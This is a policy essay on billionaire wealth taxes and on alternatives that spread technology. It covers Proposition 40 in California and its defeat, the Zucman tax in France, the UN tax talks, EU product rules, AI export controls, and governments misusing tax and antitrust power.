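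A 2% tax would take about 19 years to end Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta, where he owns about 13.4% of the company and has 60.6% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together own about 11.3% of Google's parent, Alphabet, and have 52.3% of the votes, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of wealth taxes. If they sold the same fraction of every kind of share they own, they would lose their majority in the fifth year. But they could keep it longer by first selling their non-voting shares, which Google created in 2014.

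Meta is about to do the same. In October 2026 it announced that every shareholder would receive one new non-voting share for each share they own (Dina 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). If the company in the example did this and both kinds of share sold for the same price, the founder could pay the 2% tax for 34 years with non-voting shares alone. By then the tax would have halved the fortune, but the founder would still have 58% of the votes.

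A rule about votes would affect control more directly than a wealth tax. Some Meta shareholders want a one-vote-per-share plan that would phase out the extra votes over about seven years (PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*) and leave Zuckerberg with 13.4% of the votes.

### What a tax since 1982 would have done

The effect on fortunes would be much larger. Saez and Zucman (2019), in *Progressive wealth taxation*, applied a hypothetical tax to the Forbes lists of the 400 richest Americans since 1982. A rate of 3% on wealth above $1 billion would have cut the group's share of American wealth in 2018 from about 3.5% to about 2%. At 10%, the share would have been about 1%, roughly what the 400 richest owned in 1982, according to Brookings.

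How much the tax would have taken from each person depends mostly on how long they had been a billionaire. Jeff Bezos's fortune would have been about half its actual size in 2018, and Bill Gates would have been $61 billion poorer, according to Business Insider. Gates became a billionaire in 1987, and 31 yearly payments of 3% leave 39% of a fortune. Bezos became one about a decade later, and 20 payments leave 54%. If Bezos had paid by selling stock, he would have held about 9% of Amazon in 2018 instead of about 16%, and he would have lost votes too, because Amazon has only one class of shares.

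This calculation takes the companies' growth as given and subtracts the tax, so it cannot show whether Gates or Bezos would have built or invested differently. It also assumes the government collects the tax, and most real wealth taxes have been hard to collect.

### What Europe's wealth taxes show

In 1990, 12 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed individuals on their net wealth. By 2017 only France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland still did, according to a 2018 OECD report. France then replaced its tax with a narrower one on property. Colombia, which joined the OECD in 2020, has a wealth tax too, so the number is still four.

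Most of these taxes exempted business assets if the owner helped to run the business, which Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, call the taxes' main weakness. Such an exemption covers the shares that give a founder control. The European studies are therefore better evidence about ordinary millionaires than about people like Zuckerberg.

They disagree about how much those millionaires respond. In Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate, Marius Brülhart, Jonathan Gruber, Matthias Krapf and Kurt Schmidheiny (2022) found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth that residents declared rose by at least 43% within six years. To separate the causes, they used tax records from two cantons, one of which had cut its rate much more than the other. People moving in accounted for 24% of the rise and higher house prices for 21%. Extra saving could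 explain only a small part of the rest, and Swiss banks do not report customers' balances to the tax office, so the researchers suspect that people had been hiding money and now declared more of it.

Danish banks reported their customers' wealth to the tax authority, which made hiding money harder. Katrine Jakobsen, Kristian Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and Gabriel Zucman (2020) studied a Danish reform of 1989 that cut the top rate from 2.2% to 1% and doubled the tax-free amount for married couples. They compared couples who benefited with similarly wealthy single people who did not. The couples' wealth grew faster, and the gap kept widening. The very rich gained more from the reform than the moderately rich. Some of this growth is automatic, because a fortune that avoids 1.2 points of tax a year is 10% larger after eight years even if its owner changes nothing. But the wealth of the very rich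 grew by more than that, so the old tax had probably reduced their saving.

Evidence from Norway points the other way on saving. In 2010 Norway began valuing homes for its wealth tax using a location-based formula, so similar houses on either side of a boundary could have very different taxable values. Marius Ring compared their owners and found that households facing more wealth tax saved more, and funded this partly by working more. Perhaps they were aiming for a certain sum and had to save more to reach it. Many Norwegian owners say that the tax takes money out of their companies, but Bjørneby, Markussen and Røed (2023) found no sign that it reduced employment in small and medium-sized firms. If anything, those firms hired more. Norway undervalues shares in private firms for the tax, which gives owners a reason to keep money inside them.

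More than 30 of Norway's richest residents moved abroad in 2022, after the top wealth tax rate rose to 1.1%. That was more than in the previous 13 years together. But the count has no comparison group, and Norway raised its tax on dividends at about the same time, so it doesn't show how many left because of the wealth tax. A study of Sweden and Denmark by Kleven, Landais and others (2024) estimates that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy residents by only about 2% in the long run.

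In Spain, almost every region except Madrid brought in a wealth tax, and the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid then grew by 7.5% relative to the other regions. Boll and colleagues calculate from the Spanish and Swiss results that a tax of one percentage point drives away roughly 10% of the tax base, about five times the Scandinavian figure. It is easier to move to the next canton, or to claim to live in a second home in Madrid, than to emigrate from Denmark.

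Moving and hiding therefore account for most of the revenue a government loses, and both depend heavily on the tax's design. If 10% of the tax base leaves for each percentage point of tax, a 1% wealth tax on California's billionaires would collect 88% of what it would raise if nobody moved. But even after decades, it would leave their wealth only about 15% smaller.

### How Proposition 40 worked

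In November 2025 a California health-care union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, filed a ballot measure to tax billionaires once, at 5% of their wealth. *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act* (Jimenez, 2025) was meant to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Health care would get 90% of the revenue, and education and food aid would get the rest.

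The tax was clearly designed with Europe's problems in mind. It covered wealth anywhere in the world and had no exemption for owners who ran their own companies, though it excluded directly owned real estate, which was already taxed. It applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, about five weeks after the final text came out, so moving after that date would not avoid it. The rate rose gradually between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so someone with $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million.

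Billionaires could pay over five years, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. Founders whose wealth was tied up in a private company could defer any tax above the value of their publicly traded assets until they took money out of the company or sold it, so a start-up founder would not have had to give up any votes to pay.

Boll and colleagues counted 250 billionaires in California in July 2026, with a combined wealth of $2.3 trillion. A 5 per cent tax on that wealth, less a tenth for avoidance, would raise about $104 billion. If Page and three others had already left the state, it would raise $89 billion. Saez gave the campaign unpaid advice on designing the tax, so he was not neutral, but other economists mostly questioned a different part of the calculation.

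A group led by Joshua Rauh predicted that California would lose money overall, because billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax there. The group assumed that billionaires would respond as if the 5% tax were charged every year, and that those who left would never return. At its discount rate of 1.5%, losing a year's income tax forever counts 67 times as much as losing it once. Boll and colleagues reply that people should not leave for good over a tax they will pay only once. They add that California's billionaires pay only about 0.2% of their wealth a year in state income tax, so even if all of them left, the losses would take 25 years to equal the revenue from the wealth tax.

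Much therefore depends on whether the billionaires believed the tax was a one-off. They had some reason to doubt it, because if one vote could raise $100 billion, another campaign would be tempted to try again.

### Taxing founders by their votes

One wealth tax proposal included a clause that came closer than any other to taxing control itself, apparently by accident. The tax valued exchange-traded shares at their market price, but for other business interests it presumed that a person's share of the company was at least as large as their share of the votes.

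Founders' ten-vote shares do not trade on an exchange, because they lose their extra votes when sold. If the clause applied to them and the company were worth $100 billion, the founder in the example would owe 5% of $57.7 billion instead of 5% of $12 billion. The bill would rise from $600 million to $2.9 billion, which is 24% of what the founder's shares are worth. The columnist Justin Fox pointed out that several of the state's best-known billionaires might therefore face a rate far above 5% (Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*).

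Saez and the three law professors who worked with him on the tax called this a misreading, according to TaxProf Blog's *Galle et al.: Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares* (2026). Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, accepts that they did not intend it but says the wording allows it. The text let the state tax agency treat any asset with an easily known value as publicly traded, and the agency would probably have used that power, since a founder's share becomes an ordinary share when it is sold. But founders could not be sure of this. They could submit an appraisal instead, but they would have had to show "clear and convincing evidence" that the presumed value was wrong, and would have risked a penalty of up to 40% of any underpaid tax.

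Meta told its shareholders that selling enough shares to pay the tax could cut Zuckerberg's votes to about 53%. If he sold a twentieth of his stake to pay an ordinary 5% bill, he would keep about 59%. But if the state taxed him as though he owned 60.6% of the company, matching his share of the votes, he would have to sell shares worth about 3% of the company and would keep about 54%. Meta may therefore have assumed the tax would be based on his votes, though it could also have been allowing for other costs.

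If the harsher reading had stood, founders could have avoided most of the extra tax by converting their ten-vote shares into ordinary ones before the valuation date, 31 December 2026. In the example, keeping control would have cost the founder an extra $2.3 billion. A government could use such a tax to weaken founders' control, though limiting the extra votes by law would probably be simpler.

### The deal at Meta

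Zuckerberg's tax bill at the ordinary rate would have been more than $11 billion, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax* (2026). In July 2026 he told Meta's lead independent director that he might have to sell shares. In September he told the board that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale within days, and five days later they reached a deal. Zuckerberg promised to live in California, or wherever Meta is based, for eight years while he runs the company. In return he may sell a fifth of his new non-voting shares at once, equal to 10% of his stake in Meta, and the rest gradually.

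Zuckerberg can sell the new shares for any reason, not only to pay the tax. Meta says it also wants to use them to pay for AI data centres, staff and acquisitions. If its share price doubles and returns are high enough, all shareholders will receive more of them, giving Zuckerberg more to sell without losing votes. Facebook tried something similar in 2016 and dropped it the next year after shareholders sued. The threat of a wealth tax helped to bring the idea back, and may separate wealth from control at Meta even further.

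Other founders cited the loss of control as an argument against the tax itself. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, said it would force founders like him "to sell huge chunks of our companies" (Fortune (2026)).

### The vote in November 2026

Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). Billionaires had spent $378 million to defeat it. One committee raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Brin, while the campaign for the tax raised $32.7 million. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but the talks failed.

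Opposition extended beyond the rich. Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the California Teachers Association, which usually side with Democrats, opposed the tax. They worried about how the state would divide the money and what would happen to its budget if the rich left. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that most voters under 30 supported the tax, while about seven in ten voters aged 65 or over opposed it. Voters in households earning less than $100,000 split about evenly, while closer to six in ten voters in higher-earning households opposed it.

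The same committee backed Proposition 42, which voters narrowly approved. It bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in future, and only another ballot measure can override it. The union had said it would try again in 2028, but it would now have to undo Proposition 42 as well.

Proposition 42 does not prevent Congress from passing a national wealth tax. The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*, sponsored by Pramila Jayapal, went to the House tax committee, but it has no realistic chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president.

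### France's votes on the Zucman tax

France has come closer to a tax designed for the very richest. In February 2025 the National Assembly voted 116 to 39 for a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million, a version of Zucman's G20 plan with a lower threshold. Zucman expected it to raise about €20 billion a year from some 1,800 households. Most opponents were absent from the Assembly vote, and the Senate rejected the bill in June by 188 to 129.

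Supporters tried again in the debate on the 2026 budget. On 31 October 2025, with far more members present, the Assembly rejected the tax by 228 to 172. It also rejected a softer Socialist version that exempted family and innovative companies. On the same day it narrowly approved a tax on "unproductive" wealth, such as yachts and gold. Like the older European taxes, this one left business shares alone.

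The French debate also involved control. Arthur Mensch, who runs the AI company Mistral, said he could not pay such a tax because almost all his wealth was in shares of a private company. Zucman suggested that founders in that position could pay in shares. They would then not need cash, but the state would become a shareholder in the country's leading AI developer.

### Did money decide it, or doubt?

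Spending $378 million to avoid a bill of about $100 billion was a very good investment. Brin contributed more than $100 million, which was less than 1% of the tax he would probably have owed. The tax would have passed if 3% of voters had switched sides, so advertising could have changed the result. The campaign fits Doctorow's argument that great wealth protects itself. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber studied ballot measures in several American states and found in 1999 that business groups were much better at defeating measures than at passing their own, but billionaires in California did both.

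But the same voters extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for the rich (ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026)). Many voters will tax the rich even if they doubt this way of doing it. The comparison is imperfect because the Washington and Colorado measures involved a different kind of tax and much less campaign spending than Proposition 40.

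The two California results also suggest that some people opposed this tax but not every wealth tax. As of 9 November, 52.8% had voted against Proposition 40 and 51.6% for the ban in Proposition 42. If nearly everyone voted on both, at least 1% of voters rejected the tax and also voted against the ban.

France is harder to explain by campaign spending. In a September 2025 poll for the Socialist Party, 86% of French people supported the Zucman tax, yet their representatives voted it down. Business leaders lobbied hard against it, but many deputies also believed that it would drive founders away or breach the constitution. I can only guess at motives, but the evidence from the two cases fits a mixture of the explanations better than either alone, in which money amplified real doubts.

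### Do structural measures face the same opposition?

Companies fight structural measures too. Big technology companies spend $226,000 a day, or about $82 million a year, lobbying Congress on all issues, according to an advocacy group's count that Fortune reported in April 2026. That is less than a quarter of what billionaires spent against one Californian tax. The Senate never voted on its platform bill, but the EU passed its Digital Markets Act in 2022, even though technology companies were then spending about €97 million a year on lobbying in Brussels.

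Structural measures have a political advantage because some rich companies want them. Epic Games, Microsoft and makers of rival search engines gain if a court or regulator opens up Apple or Google to competitors. Nobody with comparable money gains directly from a wealth tax, so the Californian campaign depended mainly on one union.

The 2020 Massachusetts vote on car data, which Doctorow describes, shows the difference. Carmakers spent about $25 million against the measure, but chains that sell car parts helped raise about as much for it. Three-quarters of voters approved it. The carmakers sued within weeks, and a federal judge did not dismiss their case until February 2025.

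## Which approach works across borders, and which limits governments?

Massachusetts could make carmakers open up their cars without other states doing the same, because the carmakers wanted to keep selling there. A state that taxes its billionaires has to worry that they will move away. Supporters of spreading technology see a large advantage in one government being able to start without waiting for the rest of the world.

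### Why taxed capital leaves

A tax on capital can drive away either the capital or its owner. If a country taxes the factories inside its borders, an investor can stay at home and build the next factory abroad. If it taxes everything its residents own worldwide, moving the factory doesn't avoid the tax, so the owner has to emigrate. Trammell and Patel point out that people care much more about where they live than about where their money is. They think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital more lightly than wages.

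Full automation would make it easier to move physical capital between countries. Investors rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can stop replacing its equipment and build elsewhere, which takes less time when capital grows or wears out quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then puts all the returns from both into the other country, and capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. And if machines lose 30% of their value a year, as Albrecht supposed for AI hardware, the high-tax country keeps only about a third of its stock after three years without replacements.

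Factories also have to be near workers who can run them, and robots would remove that limit. Trammell and Patel think new technology might let owners put productive machines in international waters or in space, where no country has jurisdiction.

Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. If machines alone produced growth, the country that attracted the most machines could soon outgrow everyone else and threaten anyone who tried to impose sanctions. Trammell and Patel offer only a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments both catch countries that break an agreement and commit to punishing them.

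### Following the owner

Zucman avoids much of this problem by taxing owners according to where they live. He suggests that countries keep taxing people for some years after they emigrate. A person who had lived in a country for 40 years would owe it 40/41 of the normal tax in the first year after leaving, 40/42 in the second and so on, but never less than 2% of their wealth. They could subtract any tax their new country charged.

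Suppose someone with a $10 billion fortune has lived in a country for 40 years and would owe $300 million a year there. Ten years after moving to a country that charges $50 million, they would still owe the old country $190 million a year. From the twentieth year, the 2% minimum would apply. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live, but a tax based on past residence would be harder to escape because people can give up their citizenship but can't change where they have lived.

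Other billionaires have never lived in a country that applies the tax. Zucman would let participating countries collect whatever part of the minimum tax the home country does not. Suppose someone worth $50 billion pays $100 million at home, $900 million short of the minimum. If 30% of their company's assets are in participating countries, those countries could collect $270 million, charging the company if the owner refused to pay. If Trammell and Patel are right, the company could move those assets to a haven. But it would still want to sell in the participating countries, so a charge based on sales should last longer than one based on assets.

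Governments have cooperated on tax before. Zucman cites an estimate that offshore tax evasion fell by about two-thirds in less than ten years after countries began to exchange bank information automatically. The 15% global minimum tax on multinationals is a less encouraging precedent. Its rules let participating countries tax the undertaxed profits of companies based elsewhere, and Zucman's plan copies that idea. But in 2025 members of Congress drafted a retaliatory tax, and governments then agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the system. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2026) criticises this arrangement. Americans owned about two-fifths of the world's billionaire wealth in 2024, so a similar exemption would badly weaken a billionaire tax. Zucman also accepts that his plan may require countries to renegotiate their tax treaties.

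### The talks in Nairobi

The most inclusive attempt at coordination is a United Nations tax convention, which governments are negotiating in Nairobi until 10 December 2026. They plan three more sessions in 2027 and want to give the General Assembly a final text that September (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

The United Nations drafts do not contain a wealth tax. The January *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) would oblige countries to "explore coordinated approaches" to taxing very rich people effectively, but it gives no rate. A later draft added that each country keeps the sovereign right to design its own taxes and set their level.

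Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) describes how countries argued over this wording in August. Zambia, speaking for the African Group, wanted countries to "adopt" coordinated approaches rather than explore them. Belgium asked for a separate article protecting sovereignty, with support from a dozen other countries. Brazil replied that such an article would weaken the rest of the convention. Delegates also disagreed about whether the text should define a very rich person.

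They returned to the article on 3 December, when Sierra Leone again argued for moving from exploring to acting. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, says the revised draft leaves several of the most important questions open. Both groups campaign for a stronger text, but the drafts support their reading. Even if the African Group got all the wording it wanted, each country would still have to pass its own tax.

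### What one market can do alone

The EU changed phone chargers worldwide without a treaty. Since December 2024, phones, tablets and many other small devices sold there have had to charge through a USB-C port. Apple opposed the rule for years, but every iPhone model launched since September 2023 has the port, including those sold in countries with no such law.

For example, suppose a company sells 200 million phones a year, 50 million of them in the EU, and the new port adds $1 to the cost of each. If making a separate European model costs an extra $300 million a year, obeying the rule only in Europe costs $350 million a year, compared with $200 million for obeying it everywhere.

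Software is different because a company can switch features on or off according to the user's location. Meta links WhatsApp to other apps only in Europe, and Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores there but not in most other countries.

A law requiring developers to publish their AI models would have effects everywhere, because weights published in Europe would be available worldwide. But a developer could avoid the law by leaving the market. Suppose it earns $40 billion a year, including $6 billion in the EU, and expects publishing to cost it a fifth of its revenue. It would leave the EU, because publishing would cost it $8 billion and leaving only $6 billion. If countries that provided 40% of its revenue passed the same law, leaving would cost $16 billion, so it would publish. One large market can therefore impose a rule that costs companies little, such as a common charger, but a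 rule that takes away a company's main advantage needs many countries to adopt it, much as a wealth tax does.

Acting alone can also bring retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. American trade officials threatened European service companies that December because of the EU's digital rules, though the EU has kept enforcing its platform law.

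### A club for those who share

Buterin suggests a bargain in which countries either share important technology on a schedule or grow without access to the others' markets and technology, which would give more countries a reason to join. His proposed tax on proprietary products, modelled on the EU's carbon border charge, is a milder version.

Under the carbon scheme, an importer pays what a European factory would pay for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Once the scheme is fully phased in, at a price of €80 a tonne, the charge on steel that caused two tonnes of emissions would be €160, or €100 if the producer had already paid €30 a tonne at home. A foreign government can therefore keep some of the money by pricing carbon itself, which is partly why Turkey has been building a carbon market.

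This model fits technology less well, partly because openness is harder to measure than tonnes of emissions. Also, a steelmaker that cuts its emissions can still sell its steel, but a chip designer that publishes its designs gives away what customers pay for. At a rate of 10%, the AI developer in the example would owe $600 million a year on its European sales. It would pay that rather than lose $8 billion, so the tax would raise money without spreading any technology.

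The economist William Nordhaus (2015) modelled climate clubs that put tariffs on outsiders. Small tariffs could hold a large club together when members had to charge a modest carbon price, but not when the price was very high. Likewise, the more a technology club required its members to share, the harsher its penalty for staying out would probably have to be.

The threat of exclusion from a club is weakest against the leading country. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If Europe, Japan and India formed a club without the United States, they would still need American chips even if they shared everything they had, and their economies might be the ones growing in isolation.

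A club would have more power if it included countries that the leaders depend on. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch government has largely followed American restrictions on sales to China. China would also have a good claim to membership because its companies publish the best open models, but Buterin wants diffusion to restrain authoritarian states.

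### Governments that keep technology in

The leading countries are mostly doing the opposite of what Buterin proposes. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), these controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

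In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an "AI diffusion" rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

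On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API, a website or an app, but Chinese companies would face controls when deploying overseas any model that contains restricted technology. The draft would let foreigners use the technology while making it harder for them to control it. It excludes technology that companies or researchers have already made public, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

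The strictest part of China's proposed export controls is a list of banned exports. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, the list includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters must register some transfers in advance until the final rules appear. The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, such as systems that write malicious software by themselves.

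The draft would give officials more say over China's future open releases, though it would not end them. It also makes Buterin's club harder to start, because the two countries with the most AI technology to share are both creating legal powers to withhold it.

### What the state gains

Buterin also argues that a wealth tax restrains billionaires and may strengthen governments, while diffusion restrains both. But governments have to enforce diffusion too.

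| Measure | Who enforces it | Who ends up with the money or technology | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup | Competition authority and courts | Shareholders keep the money, and the new companies get the technology | A choice of which companies to sue |
| Interoperability rule | Regulator | Rivals get a connection | A say in how products work |
| Open-source mandate | Regulator | Anyone with the skill and computers to use it | Its own copy, and the power to decide what counts as open |
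| Export control | Trade and security officials | Companies at home keep both | The power to grant or sell exemptions |
| Wealth tax | Tax authority | The treasury and whoever benefits from its spending | Revenue, and records of who owns what |

The size of a wealth tax determines how much it would strengthen governments. Governments spend roughly a third of world output, or about $37 trillion a year. Zucman's tax on billionaires would add at most $242 billion, less than 1% of that spending. Piketty's would raise 8–10% of world output in its first years, enough to increase public budgets by about a quarter, and would also build his World Sovereign Fund. Buterin's worry is therefore much more serious for Piketty's plan than for Zucman's.

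Zucman's plan would also give governments more information. Multinational companies would have to name everyone who owns more than about 1% of them, billionaires would report what they own in each country, and participating governments would exchange the reports. A democratic tax office needs this information, but a dictator could use it to find an opponent's money abroad. Dictators can already seize money at home without a tax. In November 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia detained a large group of princes and businessmen, many of them in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, and later said that settlements had recovered more than $100 billion.

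Encryption provides the best evidence that diffusion limits governments. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that let people send emails that only the recipient could read. At the time, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters published the program's code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. The United States had relaxed most of its controls by 2000, and billions of people now use strong encryption in their messaging apps.

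Open AI models are only partly similar to encryption. A person with a cheap laptop can encrypt a message that even a well-funded spy agency cannot read, but the agency can run many more copies of an open AI model than that person can. China's military already wants to use open models. Journalists and opposition groups also gain a tool that no company can take away, but the balance of power may still move towards the state. A sharing rule for products on the market would not cover systems a government builds for its own army or police.

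### Antitrust as a reward or a punishment

Governments can also abuse their power to enforce competition law for political ends, and President Richard Nixon's tapes provide unusually clear evidence of this. In April 1971 he ordered the deputy attorney general to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT. The government settled with the company that summer, around the time that an ITT subsidiary promised money for the Republican convention. Prosecutors never proved that the settlement and the promise were part of a bargain. On another 1971 tape, Nixon discussed using the threat of an antitrust case against the television networks to improve their coverage of him.

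The ITT affair led Congress to pass the Tunney Act in 1974, which requires a judge to check that an antitrust settlement serves the public interest. The law came back into the news in 2025, when the Justice Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks shortly before trial. The department then dismissed two senior antitrust officials. One of them, Roger Alford, publicly accused politically connected lobbyists of corrupting the process. The department denied the accusation.

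China's case against Alibaba looks more like a punishment. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within days officials stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and two months after the speech they opened an antitrust investigation into Alibaba. They fined it $2.8 billion in April 2021. Alibaba had been forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, so the charge was reasonable, but the timing gave other founders reason to fear punishment for criticism.

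Political motives are often hard to prove when a case has some merit. Trump promised during the 2016 campaign to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, a channel he often attacked. The Justice Department sued in 2017, and officials said they worried about higher television bills. The judge refused to let AT&T search for White House messages about the case, but he ruled for the company in 2018.

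A wealth tax with one published rate gives officials less choice, because they do not pick which billionaires owe it. A sharing rule for every model above a set size would have the same advantage. Buterin's tax would not, because somebody would have to judge how open each product is.

Tax officials can still choose whom to audit and how to value an asset. From late 2003 Russia demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes from the oil company Yukos, whose main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had financed opposition parties. The state auctioned the company's largest production unit in December 2004, and the state oil company, Rosneft, soon owned it. In 2014 an international tribunal found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos rather than collect tax. Yukos had lost in Russia's courts, and the tribunal ruled almost ten years after the auction, whereas AT&T had beaten its government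 in an ordinary court within seven months.
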